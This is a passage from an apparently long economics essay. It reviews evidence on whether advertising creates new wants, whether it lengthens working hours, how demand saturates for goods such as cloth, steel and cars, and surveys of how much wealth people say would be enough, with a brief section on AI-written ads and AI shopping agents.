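The effects of rivals' advertising are more useful for judging whether advertising increases total wants. For about four brands in five, advertising by the leading rival had no detectable effect on the brand's sales. For the others, it raised sales as often as it lowered them. So a typical extra week of advertising for an established detergent takes few customers from other detergents and brings in few people who were doing without detergent.

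This result counts against the view that big firms can produce wants on demand. But the 288 brands were familiar products that most viewers already had opinions about, and Shapiro and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for new ones. They also measured the effect of a brand advertising somewhat more or less than usual. This can't show what people would buy if they had grown up without any advertising for packaged food, which is partly what Galbraith's claim is about.

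### When advertising expands the market

People may also want something but not buy it because they forget. He and Klein (2018), in *Advertising as a reminder*, studied the Dutch State Lottery, which has run since 1726 and which almost everyone in the Netherlands already knows about. They had minute-by-minute records of television and radio advertisements and of online ticket sales in 2014. The lottery did not control the exact minute at which an advertisement aired, so He and Klein could compare sales just before it with sales just after.

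A lottery advertisement that reached one per cent of the population raised online ticket sales by 1.7 per cent over the next hour. The effect was gone in about three hours. He and Klein argue that it would have lasted longer if the advertisements had told people about a big jackpot or made them like lotteries more, rather than reminding them to buy a ticket. The advertisements seem to have done more than make people buy sooner, because they raised sales shortly before the six o'clock deadline on the day of the draw, when hardly any later purchases remained to bring forward. Using a model of how people forget and remember, He and Klein estimated that online sales would have been 15.7 per cent lower without the reminders. However, about 90 per cent of tickets were sold offline, and some people may have bought online instead of in a shop.

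Reminding people doesn't fit any of the three accounts very well. The viewer learns nothing new and wants a ticket no more than she did last week. By the definitions used here, the extra sales come from an existing want. A firm can gain only so much this way, since it can't remind people of things they never meant to buy.

Advertising expanded the market for antidepressants much more. Only the United States and New Zealand allow firms to advertise prescription drugs by brand to the public, and the first American television advertisements for antidepressants appeared in 1999. In *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals*, Shapiro (2018) again compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, using monthly prescriptions from 1997 to 2003. When one firm advertised more, its rivals also sold more. He estimated that spending an extra dollar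 per 100 people on Zoloft advertising in January 2002 immediately led to about 70,000 more antidepressant prescriptions, only about 20,000 of them for Zoloft.

The likely reason is that viewers can end up taking a different drug from the one advertised. Under American rules, these advertisements spend most of their time on the illness, how the drug works and its side effects. A viewer may remember that there is a treatment for his symptoms, forget its name, and see a doctor who prefers another brand. Patients also often have to try several antidepressants, so some who begin with Zoloft move on to something else. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #23* illustrates this with invented figures. Before a campaign, 5 per cent of people take Prozac and 15 per cent take another antidepressant. Soon afterwards the figures are 9 and 21 per cent, and in the long run they are 7.5 and 22.5 per cent.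 Prozac loses part of its gain, but the total share of people on antidepressants stays at 30 per cent, up from 20 per cent before the campaign.

Shapiro found that 90 per cent of an antidepressant advertisement's effect on which brand people took wore off within two months, while its effect on whether they took any antidepressant lasted about three times as long. A researcher who used the same data but did not allow for where firms chose to advertise would have concluded that the campaigns mostly took customers from rival brands.

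A firm has less reason to advertise when its advertisements also increase its competitors' sales. Shapiro estimated that if antidepressant makers had set their advertising together, they would have bought about four times as much as in his model of competing firms and sold 18 per cent more antidepressants, although he regards these figures as upper limits. Producers of milk, beef and orange juice do advertise jointly. Most firms do not, so each pays the full cost of a campaign that also brings customers to its competitors. Competition therefore discourages the advertising that adds most to total wants, but gives firms no such reason to avoid advertising that takes customers from rivals.

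In *Promoting Wellness*, Shapiro (2022) found that 10 per cent more antidepressant advertising led to 0.3 per cent more new prescriptions, which cost about $32 million, and was followed by a fall in absence from work worth about $770 million. He found no rise in side effects or in the number of patients who stopped taking their pills. The advertising looks more like telling Reisman's man with pneumonia about penicillin than like contriving a taste for tailfins, because people already wanted to feel better before they saw it.

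Advertising seems most likely to expand a market when many people have a use for the product but have not thought of buying it or have not got round to it. Few shoppers are in that position with detergent.

### Tastes that people learn

Week-by-week studies miss the effects of advertising and habit over a lifetime. Economists can look for these effects in people who move. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) combined Americans' purchases of packaged goods with records of where they had lived before. Brands that are popular in one state are often minor in another. A person who moves sees the same products, prices and advertisements as her new neighbours, so if she still buys differently from them, the difference must come from her life before the move.

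When people moved between states, about 60 per cent of the gap between the old state and the new one in how often people chose a brand closed immediately. The rest closed slowly, and half of it remained after about twenty years. Suppose people choose a certain coffee 60 per cent of the time in one state and 20 per cent of the time in another. Someone who moves from the first state to the second will soon choose it about 36 per cent of the time, and two decades later about 28 per cent of the time. Bronnenberg and colleagues concluded that learned preferences explain about 40 per cent of the differences in brands' market shares between regions and make it hard for new brands to break into the market.

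This finding supports Hayek's remark that people learn most of their wants from what is around them. It also partly supports Galbraith, because what is around them includes decades of marketing. It doesn't settle whether tastes really change. Stigler and Becker argued that listening to music builds up a kind of capital, so the same stable taste yields more pleasure each time. A lifelong coffee drinker might have built up the same sort of capital in her brand. More to the point, the movers had learned to prefer one brand of coffee to another, but nothing in the study suggests that they had learned to want more coffee.

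Work may also shape what people value. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), Samuel Bowles surveyed evidence that markets and other economic institutions influence people's values and personalities as well as their purchases. He cited, for example, the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who found that people whose jobs let them make their own decisions come to value independence more in the rest of their lives, including in how they raise their children. If so, changes in people's work will also change some of what they want, though the new wants may not be for anything a firm can sell.

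### Advertisements that AI writes, delivers or reads

A firm can now have an AI system write a different advertisement for every viewer at almost no cost. This does little to solve the measurement problem that Lewis and Rao found, because people's spending is still erratic. A firm that tests a hundred advertisements has a hundred small effects to detect and fewer people to test each one on. Clicks are much easier to count, but a click may come from a rival's customer, from someone who was about to buy anyway, or from someone who had never considered the product, and only the last of these expands the market. An experiment in which AI-written advertisements get more clicks than human-written ones therefore doesn't show whether they increase total wants.

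Suppose AI doubles the number of customers each firm's campaign wins, from 30 to 60. Under the formula with γ, if advertising in that market is pure business stealing, each brand still sells 100 (100 + 60 − 60). If γ is a half, each sells 130 instead of 115. The formula therefore implies that better advertising adds to total wants only in markets where advertising already did.

Advertising inside chatbots may both shift customers between sellers and bring in new buyers. A woman who asks a chatbot for a hotel in Lisbon has already decided to go there, so a hotel that pays to appear in the answer will mostly take her from another hotel. Search engines have sold such places for years. When eBay switched off some of its search advertisements as an experiment, Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that its regular customers kept buying much as before, and that the advertisements had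 increased purchases only among new or infrequent customers. But people also tell chatbots about poor sleep, sore backs and dull weekends without having any product in mind. Suggesting a product at that point resembles advertising an antidepressant to someone who didn't know he could get treatment, and it may well bring in new buyers.

AI agents that shop for people are a different audience for advertising. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues sent AI agents to a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to favour those the shop endorsed. A product could gain substantial market share when its seller's AI system made small changes to its description to suit the agents. Each agent was told to buy one item of a given kind, so a seller could gain only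 at another seller's expense.

An agent that works through its owner's shopping list is in the same position. It may even weaken advertising that expands the market, because it reorders without reminders. Its effect on what she wants depends more on how much she lets it choose. If she asks for something nice for the weekend, the agent may buy a kind of food she has never tried, and she may go on wanting it for years.

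## Whether advertising raises total spending and working hours

Advertising can keep people employed by giving them new wants only if it raises total spending, since winning customers from another firm adds nothing to the total. A household that wants more things can save less, borrow or earn more. Households can't cut their savings or add to their debts for ever, so the response that matters most for employment is working longer to pay for the new things. Economists call this the work-and-spend cycle.

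### Which comes first, advertising or spending

Total advertising and total consumer spending rise and fall together. This may be because advertisements persuade people to spend more, or because firms set their advertising budgets as a percentage of sales.

In 1972 the economists Taylor and Weiserbs concluded from annual American figures that advertising raised consumption. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption: An Analysis of Causality*, objected that a year is too long a unit to separate cause from effect. Nearly all of a campaign's effect on a product's sales comes within a year, and so does most of the response of advertising budgets to sales.

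Ashley and his co-authors used quarterly American figures from 1956 to 1975 to test whether advertising and spending cause each other. By their test, advertising causes spending if past advertising and past spending together give better forecasts of spending than past spending alone. They fitted their equations to the first 60 quarters and used them to forecast the other 20, one quarter at a time. Adding past advertising reduced the average squared error in forecasting spending on goods by 5 per cent, which could easily be chance. Adding past spending reduced the error in forecasting advertising by 26 per cent. Over a few quarters, then, advertising seems to follow spending more than the reverse.

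The strongest link in the data was between advertising and spending in the same quarter, and a forecast from past quarters can't show which of them moved first. The paper also warns that its method could not detect very slow effects, such as advertising changing a country's culture.

Later work has not settled the matter. In *The macroeconomic relationship between advertising and consumption*, Jung and Seldon (1995) report that most earlier studies found no effect of advertising on consumption. They also report Berndt's criticism that the 1980 study by Ashley and his co-authors used seasonally adjusted figures for advertising but not for spending, which can bias such tests. However, Ashley's team had expected this bias to favour the view that advertising drives spending, so it is unlikely to explain why they found the opposite. Chowdhury found no link between advertising and consumption in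 British data for 1960 to 1991, but did find one between advertising and unemployment. Molinari and Turino conclude that the results are contradictory overall, with some evidence of influence in both directions in the United States.

The largest estimate comes from *The Impact of Advertising on Aggregate Consumption* (Marattin, 2008), which used quarterly Italian data for 1980 to 2000 and found that 10 per cent more advertising raised total consumption by 0.34 per cent at first and 1.6 per cent in the long run. The long-run figure is hard to believe because it is more than ten times the effect that Shapiro and colleagues found television advertising had on the median brand's own sales, and total consumption should respond less than a brand's sales do. The more likely explanation seems to be that Italian firms advertised more when Italians had more to spend, though advertising for new products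 may be far more powerful than advertising for familiar ones.

### Advertising and the length of the working year

In *Advertising and Hours of Work in U.S. Manufacturing, 1919–75*, Brack and Cowling (1980) asked why weekly hours among production workers in manufacturing had barely changed since 1945, even though their wages had risen steadily and people usually take some of a pay rise as free time. The average American working week had fallen from 53.2 hours in 1900 to 39.6 in 1979, but largely because more women and office workers had taken jobs.

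In a later version of the study, Brack and Cowling related these workers' hours between 1919 and 1976 to their wages and to the amount of advertising. A 10 per cent rise in wages was associated with 3.2 per cent shorter hours, and a 10 per cent rise in advertising with 1.8 per cent longer hours, an elasticity of 0.18. Advertising grew by 150 per cent over the period, so they multiplied 150 by 0.18 and concluded that the work year in 1976 was 27 per cent longer than it would have been without that growth.

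Multiplying 0.18 by 150 per cent to get 27 per cent overstates the effect, because an elasticity describes small changes. Compounding the effect over a rise that large gives 2.5^0.18 = 1.18, or 18 per cent. So if a factory worker put in 2,000 hours in 1976, the estimate implies about 1,700 hours without the extra advertising, rather than about 1,575. The extra 300 hours are still more than seven working weeks. Cowling later described the 27 per cent as a rough guide.

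Fraser and Paton (2003), in *Does advertising increase labour supply?*, found that British men and women worked longer when there was more advertising between 1952 and 1997. In their forecasting tests, advertising helped to predict hours, but not the reverse. Cowling and Poolsombat, in *Advertising And Labour Supply*, found in American data up to 2001 that 10 per cent more advertising went with about 1.2 per cent longer weekly hours for men and 1.7 per cent for women, and with a 2.6 per cent longer year for production workers in manufacturing. Cowling, Poolsombat and Tomlinson (2011), in *Advertising and labour supply*, again found a significant link between advertising and American working hours.

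Cowling and Poolsombat's estimates imply that taxes and advertising matter about equally in explaining why Americans work so much more than Europeans. The economist Edward Prescott had attributed the difference to European taxes. Cowling and Poolsombat replied that advertising matters much more, because their coefficient on advertising was 0.124 for men and their coefficient on taxes only 0.014. But they measured advertising in logarithms and taxes in percentage points, so the two coefficients aren't directly comparable. The tax coefficient means that each extra point of tax goes with 1.4 per cent shorter hours. The French tax rate they cite is 20 points above the American one, which implies about 24 per cent shorter hours. They put French advertising at a tenth of the American level, which implies about 25 per cent shorter hours.

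Together, the two estimates would make a French man's working week about 43 per cent shorter than an American's, if nothing else differed. France's 35-hour week is only 12.5 per cent shorter than a 40-hour one. Because the predicted gap is so much larger, the estimates probably include the effects of other things that changed over the same years.

### Why two rising series can mislead

Suppose two strangers each toss a coin once a year for fifty years, stepping right for heads and left for tails. A chart of their positions will often suggest a close relationship, because two lines that drift for long enough usually drift either together or apart. In 1974, Clive Granger, who co-wrote the 1980 study, and Paul Newbold generated pairs of unrelated wandering series on a computer, and the usual statistical test showed a significant relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs.

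Advertising, wages, television ownership, household debt and women's paid employment all rose in the United States after 1945, while working hours, which had been falling, levelled off. Almost anything that grew quickly after the war would therefore seem to explain why hours stopped falling. Brack and Cowling used ordinary regression, which does little to distinguish a cause from trends that merely coincide.

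Later researchers tested for cointegration, a stable long-run relationship that the series return to after they drift away from it. It is as if the two walkers were tied together with a long rope. Each could still end up almost anywhere, but the distance between them couldn't grow without limit. Fraser and Paton used this method, as did Cowling and Poolsombat, who found a stable relationship for both men's and women's weekly hours. Their largest estimate was for manufacturing workers, but for that group one version of the test found a relationship and the other did not.

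Even a real link between advertising and working hours doesn't show which one affects the other, or whether something else drives both. Testing whether one predicts the other helps establish the direction of causation, but it can mislead when firms look ahead. If car makers expect a boom, they will advertise before it starts, and their factories will run overtime during it. Advertising would then predict longer hours without causing them.

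These studies also assume that workers choose their own hours. If employers set them, longer hours may be weak evidence of what workers want to buy.

### A model in which advertising makes people dissatisfied

Molinari and Turino avoided some of these problems by building a model of the whole American economy, in which firms choose their advertising and households choose how much to work, spend and save. Households get satisfaction from C − B, their consumption minus the extra amount that advertising makes them need. They dislike each extra hour of work more than the one before. When B rises, extra spending becomes more valuable to households, so they work longer to earn the money for it.

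If all firms advertise equally, the effect of advertising on people's willingness to work is B = (1 − γ) × A, where γ is again the degree to which rivals' advertisements cancel out and A is the effect if none cancelled out. Advertising therefore has no effect on willingness to work when γ is one and its full effect when γ is zero.

Suppose a woman earns £20 an hour, works 40 hours a week and spends the £800, and A is £160. In a simplified version of the model, she works until her hours multiplied by C − B equal 32,000, the same as 40 × £800 before there was any advertising.

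| γ | B | Hours a week | Spending | Spending minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | 40.0 | £800 | £800 |
| 0.593 | £65 | 41.7 | £833 | £768 |
| 0 | £160 | 44.2 | £884 | £724 |

In the last row, she works four hours more and buys £84 more, but feels as she would have felt on £724.

Molinari and Turino fitted the full model to quarterly American data on consumption, output, hours, investment and advertising from 1976 to 2006. They first treated every value of γ between zero and one as equally likely. Fitting the model to the data narrowed the range to 0.35–0.82, with an average of 0.593. They then compared the fitted economy with the same economy under a ban on advertising.

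| Long-run effect of advertising | Estimate | 90 per cent range | If γ were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | +6.79% | 0.4% to 17.3% | −1.56% |
| Hours worked | +11.0% | 1.6% to 25.3% | +0.99% |
| GDP | +6.43% | 0.5% to 16.9% | −1.55% |
| Wages | −2.47% | −6.3% to −0.3% | 0 |

If γ were one, people would work slightly more and consume less, because some of them would be making advertisements instead of goods. At the estimated value, people supply more labour, which lowers wages. Firms use the extra labour to produce more, and consumption rises, but by less than hours worked.

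Molinari and Turino judged households' welfare by their tastes both with and without advertising, and found that advertising made them worse off by both standards. By the tastes they would have without advertising, the loss was equivalent to 5.3 per cent of their consumption. A moderate rise in working hours could have helped them, because firms in the model have some monopoly power and would otherwise produce too little. But the estimated rise is too big. People work 7 per cent more than they would in a perfectly competitive economy and consume only 2 per cent more.

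Molinari and Turino used data to estimate the size of these effects, but their model's assumptions had already fixed the direction. The model assumes that advertising works by making people dissatisfied and that γ cannot exceed one, so advertising can never reduce working hours in it. It also leaves out advertisements that inform people, so no data could have led Molinari and Turino to conclude that advertisements mostly inform. Because the data include no years without advertising, the 11 per cent compares the United States with a hypothetical economy simulated from the model's equations.

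The strength of advertising in the model also depends partly on the assumption that firms advertise only as much as is profitable. Molinari and Turino chose this strength, rather than estimating it, so that the model's firms would spend 2.9 per cent of GDP on advertising, the share they calculated for real firms. If real firms spend more than is profitable, advertising is weaker than the model assumes. Shapiro and colleagues found that most of the established brands they studied did overspend on television advertising.

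Even in this model, a temporary burst of advertising hardly changes total output. People spend more for some months by saving less, so investment falls. Hours rise a little, mainly because more people are making advertisements.

### What happened when television arrived

The nearest thing to an experiment comes from the early years of American television. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission unexpectedly stopped licensing new stations and did not resume until 1952, so some counties got television years before others.

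Kim (2022), in *Television and American consumerism*, used national business census data and found that retail sales grew 3 to 4 per cent more in counties with television than in those without. The effect appeared only in durable goods, and cars made up a third of it. Cars are highly visible purchases, so this fits Galbraith's view that people learn their wants from advertising and from their neighbours.

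This is better evidence than a correlation over time, because both groups of counties went through the same national booms and slumps. But television brought programmes as well as advertisements, and viewers may have wanted a car because families in the comedies had one. Kim also found that the arrival of television coincided with more road building and more births. Television may have spread the ideal of suburban family life, as historians have argued, or stations may have served places where suburbs were already growing and families would have bought cars anyway. Some of the extra sales may have replaced sales by dealers in counties without television, or spending on services such as the cinema, which retail figures largely leave out.

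Sales figures also don't show whether people worked more to pay for their purchases. Fenton and Koenig (2025), in *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations*, used Social Security records to follow people's employment as television spread in the 1940s and 1950s. They found that the launch of a station lowered the probability of working by about 0.3 percentage points, mostly because older people retired sooner, whereas a work-and-spend cycle should have raised it. The effect on people under 50 was about a third as large and too small to distinguish from zero, according to the American Economic Association's *Entertainment technology and work behavior* (2025).

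These records show whether people had jobs but not how many hours they worked, so some viewers may have worked more overtime to pay for a car. Still, if television made Americans spend more, it didn't do so by bringing more of them into work. Saving less and borrowing more are more likely explanations.

### Free entertainment and leisure

Fenton and Koenig's finding is easier to understand if advertising also makes free time more enjoyable. Advertisers paid for the programmes, and someone who used to take a Saturday shift may prefer to stay home when there is something good to watch.

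Greenwood, Ma and Yorukoglu (2024), in *You Will*, built this effect into a model of the American economy. In the model, firms advertise to tell people their prices. The advertising pays for free media, such as search engines, maps and videos, which make each hour of leisure more enjoyable. When online advertising arrives, it reaches likely buyers at lower cost and pays for more free media. People take more leisure, especially those without a college degree. They earn less and buy fewer ordinary goods, which cancels most of what they gain from the extra leisure, but they are better off overall because of the new media.

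Richer people pay a disproportionate share of the cost of advertising, because that cost is included in the price of goods and they buy at higher prices.

In Molinari and Turino's model, advertising makes people work more and leaves them worse off, while in Greenwood and colleagues' model it makes people work less and leaves them better off. Most of the difference comes from Greenwood and colleagues' assumption that advertisements inform people and pay for entertainment but don't create wants. Real advertising probably does all three. Neither model can show whether the effect on wants or the effect on leisure is larger, and the television evidence, which combines them, points to a small fall in employment. Fenton and Koenig conclude that entertainment reduces work by less than earlier models implied, so the leisure effect may also be modest.

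Greenwood and colleagues, citing work by Rachel, add that if free entertainment draws people away from work, fewer of them do research and growth slows. Advertising would then weaken one of the main sources of new wants, the invention of new products.

Television can also change people's work for reasons unrelated to wants or leisure. Nieto Castro (2020), in *Television and the Labour Supply*, found that Britain's switch to digital television reduced the time mothers spent on housework, but not the time fathers spent on it. Television may have kept the children busy, which left mothers more time for their careers. If mothers did more paid work as a result, a researcher who looked only at hours might mistake this for an effect of advertising.

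### Advertising's share of the economy

Advertising spending stayed at about 2 per cent of American GDP from 1935 to 2019, according to Greenwood and colleagues, while newspapers gave way to television and television to the internet. Because the economy grew, real advertising spending per American still rose, from an average of $112 a year in the 1940s to $439 in the 1990s, by Cowling and Poolsombat's calculation in 1982 dollars.

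Advertising's share of world GDP has risen recently. In June 2026 the advertising group WPP forecast global advertising revenue of $1.3 trillion for the year, excluding American political advertising. That is about 1 per cent of world output, which is a little over $120 trillion. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) described this as the highest share since 1999, above the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000. By October the research firm WARC expected growth of 11.9 per cent for the year, to $1.34 trillion, as reported in Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). In December WPP and the forecaster Madison and Wall both expected growth of 11 per cent in 2026 and slower growth in 2027, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026).

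The share of income that American firms spend on advertising hardly changed between 1935 and 2019, though Americans became several times richer. This counts against the view that firms in affluent economies must create more and more wants to keep people buying, since one would then expect the share to grow. But it doesn't show that advertising is unimportant, because each dollar may have become more persuasive, particularly once television arrived. The share would also stay steady if firms simply budgeted a fixed percentage of sales to defend their position against rivals.

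The recent rise in advertising has several causes that have little to do with satiated customers. Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026) reports that firms advertised more during the pandemic to justify higher prices, and have kept doing so. Online platforms let millions of small businesses advertise for the first time, and Chinese companies are seeking customers abroad because demand at home is weak. Much of this advertising competes for existing spending. AI companies are also promoting new products, some of which may create new wants.

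WPP expects advertising to become the main way of paying for free and low-priced consumer AI services. It forecasts that advertising in AI-generated search results will grow from $5.1 billion in 2026 to more than $100 billion by 2030. If that happens, part of the rise in advertising will pay for services that people enjoy in their spare time, as it once paid for television programmes. Those services may make time off more attractive as well as giving people more to buy.

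## Which wants fill up as goods get cheaper, and which do not

How many new wants firms have to create depends on how quickly people get enough of the things they already buy. Food is the classic example of a good people get enough of. In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel reported that poorer families spent a larger share of their budgets on food, and later economists have found the same in many countries. An Engel curve shows how much people spend on a good at each level of income when prices stay the same.

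### Food and its falling share

The Engel curve for food rises, but more and more slowly. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) estimates that when an average American household spends 10 per cent more in total, it spends about 3.7 per cent more on food and other farm goods. Suppose a family spends £20,000 a year, £5,000 of it on food. At that rate, it would spend about £6,500 on food when its total spending reached £40,000, and about £8,400 at £80,000. Food's share of its budget would fall from 25 per cent to 16 and then to 10.

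According to *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy* (Greenwood and Uysal, 2004), food fell from 44 per cent of US household spending in 1900 to 15 per cent a century later. Its share fell even though Americans started paying other people to do much of their cooking. They made 92 per cent of their baked goods at home in 1900 and 22 per cent in 1965. Clothing is the only other large category whose share fell similarly. Spending on medical care overtook spending on food.

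In Greenwood and Uysal's model, people always want more food, but its share of spending falls because more kinds of other goods become available. Suppose a woman spends four times as much on food as on each other good she buys. If she buys five other goods, food takes four ninths of her budget, or 44 per cent. If she buys 23 others, food takes four parts in 27, or 15 per cent, though her appetite for it is the same. Measuring how much more people buy when the price falls helps show whether a want has filled up.

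### Cotton, steel and cars

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, compiled up to two centuries of American figures on prices, sales and jobs in three industries. In 1958 American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers, and steelworks more than 500,000. By 2011 the mills employed 16,000 and the steelworks 100,000. But *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) points out that before these losses, machines had been replacing labour in these industries for a century or more while employment grew.

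In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothes. Cloth was expensive, and families made much of it at home. Power looms reached American mills in 1814, and over the century hourly output per worker in cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold. As cloth got cheaper, Americans bought second and third sets of clothes, and total cloth consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full wardrobes and were already using cloth for curtains and sofas. Looms kept improving and prices kept falling, but people bought little more cloth, and the mills cut jobs. Steel followed the same course after American firms adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, as did cars after Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913.

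The number of jobs in an industry is the quantity it sells divided by the quantity each worker makes. Suppose a weaver earns £80 a day and makes ten yards of cloth a day, so a yard costs £8 if there are no other costs. Townspeople would buy nothing at £10 a yard and 5,000 yards a day if cloth were free, and their purchases rise evenly as the price falls. Then new looms arrive one after another, each doubling what a weaver can make and so halving the price.

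| Price of a yard | Yards sold a day | Yards per weaver | Weavers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| £4 | 3,000 | 20 | 150 |
| £2 | 4,000 | 40 | 100 |
| £1 | 4,500 | 80 | 56 |
| 50p | 4,750 | 160 | 30 |

When the price falls from £8 to £4, sales triple. Output per weaver has only doubled, so the mill takes on fifty people. When output per weaver doubles again and the price falls to £2, sales rise by only a third, and the mill lets fifty people go. Employment grows if sales more than double each time the price halves, and shrinks if they rise by less than that.

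Economists express the rule with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. A one per cent rise in output per worker changes employment by about ε − 1 per cent. Bessen's rough estimates of ε for the start and end of his records differ widely.

| | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
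| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

With an elasticity of 0.02, a 10 per cent rise in output per weaver adds 0.2 per cent to sales and removes about 9 per cent of the jobs.

Bessen explains the decline with an idea from the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit. People have many uses for cloth and value some much more than others. When the price is high, they buy cloth only for the uses they value most, such as a first coat, so a lower price leads them to buy it for many more. Once cloth is cheap enough for curtains, few uses remain to be added. Bessen shows that for several common distributions of these values, the elasticity of demand must fall below one if the price keeps falling.

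He also fitted a more flexible curve that allowed the elasticity to stay constant, and in all three industries it clearly fell. Without this check, the result could look like an assumption, since his list of uses is fixed and allows no new ones.

Imports also eliminated many mill jobs. Bessen attributes 71 per cent of the textile job losses between 1950 and 2011 to rising productivity without enough new demand. For jobs lost after 1995, the share is about 35 per cent, largely because Americans were buying clothes sewn abroad from foreign cloth.

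Bessen measured demand in yards, tons and vehicles, without adjusting for quality. If cars get cheaper and a driver spends the savings on a quieter one with better brakes, Bessen still counts one car. An elasticity of 0.15 therefore means that Americans have about as many new cars as they want, which fits David George's remark that a third car is probably too many for a household. They may still be willing to pay for better ones.

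Bessen expected computers to do less harm to jobs in services, where he thought customers had more unmet wants. Between 1984 and 2007, a typical level of computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 per cent a year in manufacturing industries and gains of about 1 per cent a year in other industries. When he allowed for lasting differences between industries, the effect was negative for both groups, but still clearly worse for manufacturing.

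Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, limits his argument to the next ten or twenty years. If AI makes financial advice or health care very cheap, people may get enough of those too, and employment in those industries could rise and then fall as it did in textile mills. His argument also assumes that machines help workers rather than replace them entirely. If a mill needs no weavers, selling more cloth creates no weaving jobs.

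### From farms to factories to services

When people have enough cloth, they spend their money on something else. Over the past two centuries, workers in rich countries have moved from farms to factories and then to services, and economists have two explanations. Suppose better machinery halves the price of food. The first explanation, the price effect, is that people eat a little more, but not twice as much, so spending on food falls and farms need fewer workers. The second, the income effect, is that cheaper food leaves people with more money, and they spend most of it on other things.

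Comin and colleagues estimated the effects of income and prices using data on employment, incomes and prices in 39 countries since the Second World War. For the shift between farming and manufacturing, income accounts for 98 per cent of the change within countries that their model predicts, and prices for 2 per cent. For the shift between manufacturing and services, income alone accounts for 84 per cent and prices alone for 27 per cent. These add up to more than 100 because incomes and prices moved together. Even if all of the overlap is attributed to prices, income still explains 73 per cent.

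Their estimates also help explain why manufacturing grew and then shrank. In Tanzania in 2000, a one per cent rise in total spending went with a 1.15 per cent rise in spending on manufactured goods, so these goods took a growing share of spending. In the Netherlands the figure was 0.95, and the share was falling. A fridge, for example, changes from what economists call a luxury to a necessity as ownership spreads from a few people to nearly everyone.

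The 73 per cent is a share of the change the model predicts, and the model fits services less well than farming. The economist Timo Boppart, who studied only the United States, found that income and prices mattered about equally. Comin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to his assumption that buyers become less responsive to prices as the economy grows, and partly to his treating farming and manufacturing as one sector. When they applied their own method to his grouping of sectors, they attributed 26 per cent of the change in the United States to prices.

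This seems to conflict with Bessen, who stresses how cheap cloth became. Between 1810 and 2011, average American incomes rose thirtyfold after inflation, while output per hour of work in cotton mills rose more than 800-fold. But Bessen was explaining the number of jobs in one industry, while Comin and colleagues were explaining how jobs divide among three very large sectors. In Bessen's main equation, demand depends on the price of cloth relative to wages, so a pay rise has the same effect as a price cut. Cheaper cloth also helped make people richer, so even a shift caused by rising income may have begun with automation.

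The evidence suggests that sectors still differ in how spending on them responds to income as people get rich, although economists used to build models in which these differences fade and everyone eventually divides extra money in fixed proportions. Comin and colleagues found much the same differences among American households above and below the median income, and similar ones in India. Imas reports in *What will be scarce?* that the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in 2022, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

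There is no sign yet that demand for services as a whole is levelling off, but demand for any particular service still could, as it did for cotton. People may have as many bank accounts and phone calls as they want while spending more on physiotherapy, and the statistics would still show services growing steadily. The growth of such a broad category therefore depends partly on new services replacing the ones people have had enough of.

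### How much money would be enough?

Economists often assume that wants in general have no limit, even if the want for bread does. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain 2022) describes a test of this assumption. The psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked about 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and then choose one of eight imaginary lotteries. The prizes started at $10,000 and rose tenfold each time to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. The chance of winning was the same in every lottery, so anyone with unlimited wants had good reason to choose the largest prize.

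Only a minority in each country chose the largest sum, from 8 per cent in China to 39 per cent in Indonesia. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough, according to Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022). In India and Russia, most people chose $1 million or less.

*Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that many people chose a prize between $1 million and $10 million, few chose $1 billion, and a large group chose $100 billion. In one round of the survey, 32 per cent of Americans chose $100 billion. Younger people and city dwellers were more likely to choose the top prize, while sex, education and social class made little difference.

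People pay nothing to enter an imaginary lottery and lose nothing by turning down a larger prize. Someone may choose $10 million because $100 billion would bring bodyguards and begging letters, or because she thinks nobody should be that rich, and still buy more every year. Others may have chosen the top prize for reasons that have little to do with shopping. Those who chose it were more likely to say they would use the money to help others or solve social problems, but most would still have spent it on themselves, and they didn't value helping others more than other people did.

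The sums people chose are also much larger than what they have. Invested at 3 per cent, $10 million pays $300,000 a year, while world output is about $15,000 a person. Giving everyone $300,000 a year would require the world economy to grow twentyfold, which would take more than 140 years at the 2.1 per cent annual growth that Keynes's eightfold rise required. Even giving everyone $30,000 a year, the return on $1 million, would require output to double.

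Bain and Bongiorno have good evidence against the literal claim that everyone's wants are unlimited. Employment depends on the weaker condition that most people would spend more if they had more, and nearly all the answers they collected support that. The answers also reflect only what people could imagine buying in 2022.

Bain thinks the differences between countries show that social influences such as advertising can affect wants, but the survey didn't measure advertising. Reynolds reports that the share of people choosing the top prize was similar in richer and poorer countries, although richer countries encourage luxury and consumption more. If advertising made people insatiable, one would expect that share to differ.

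### Wants that depend on what others have

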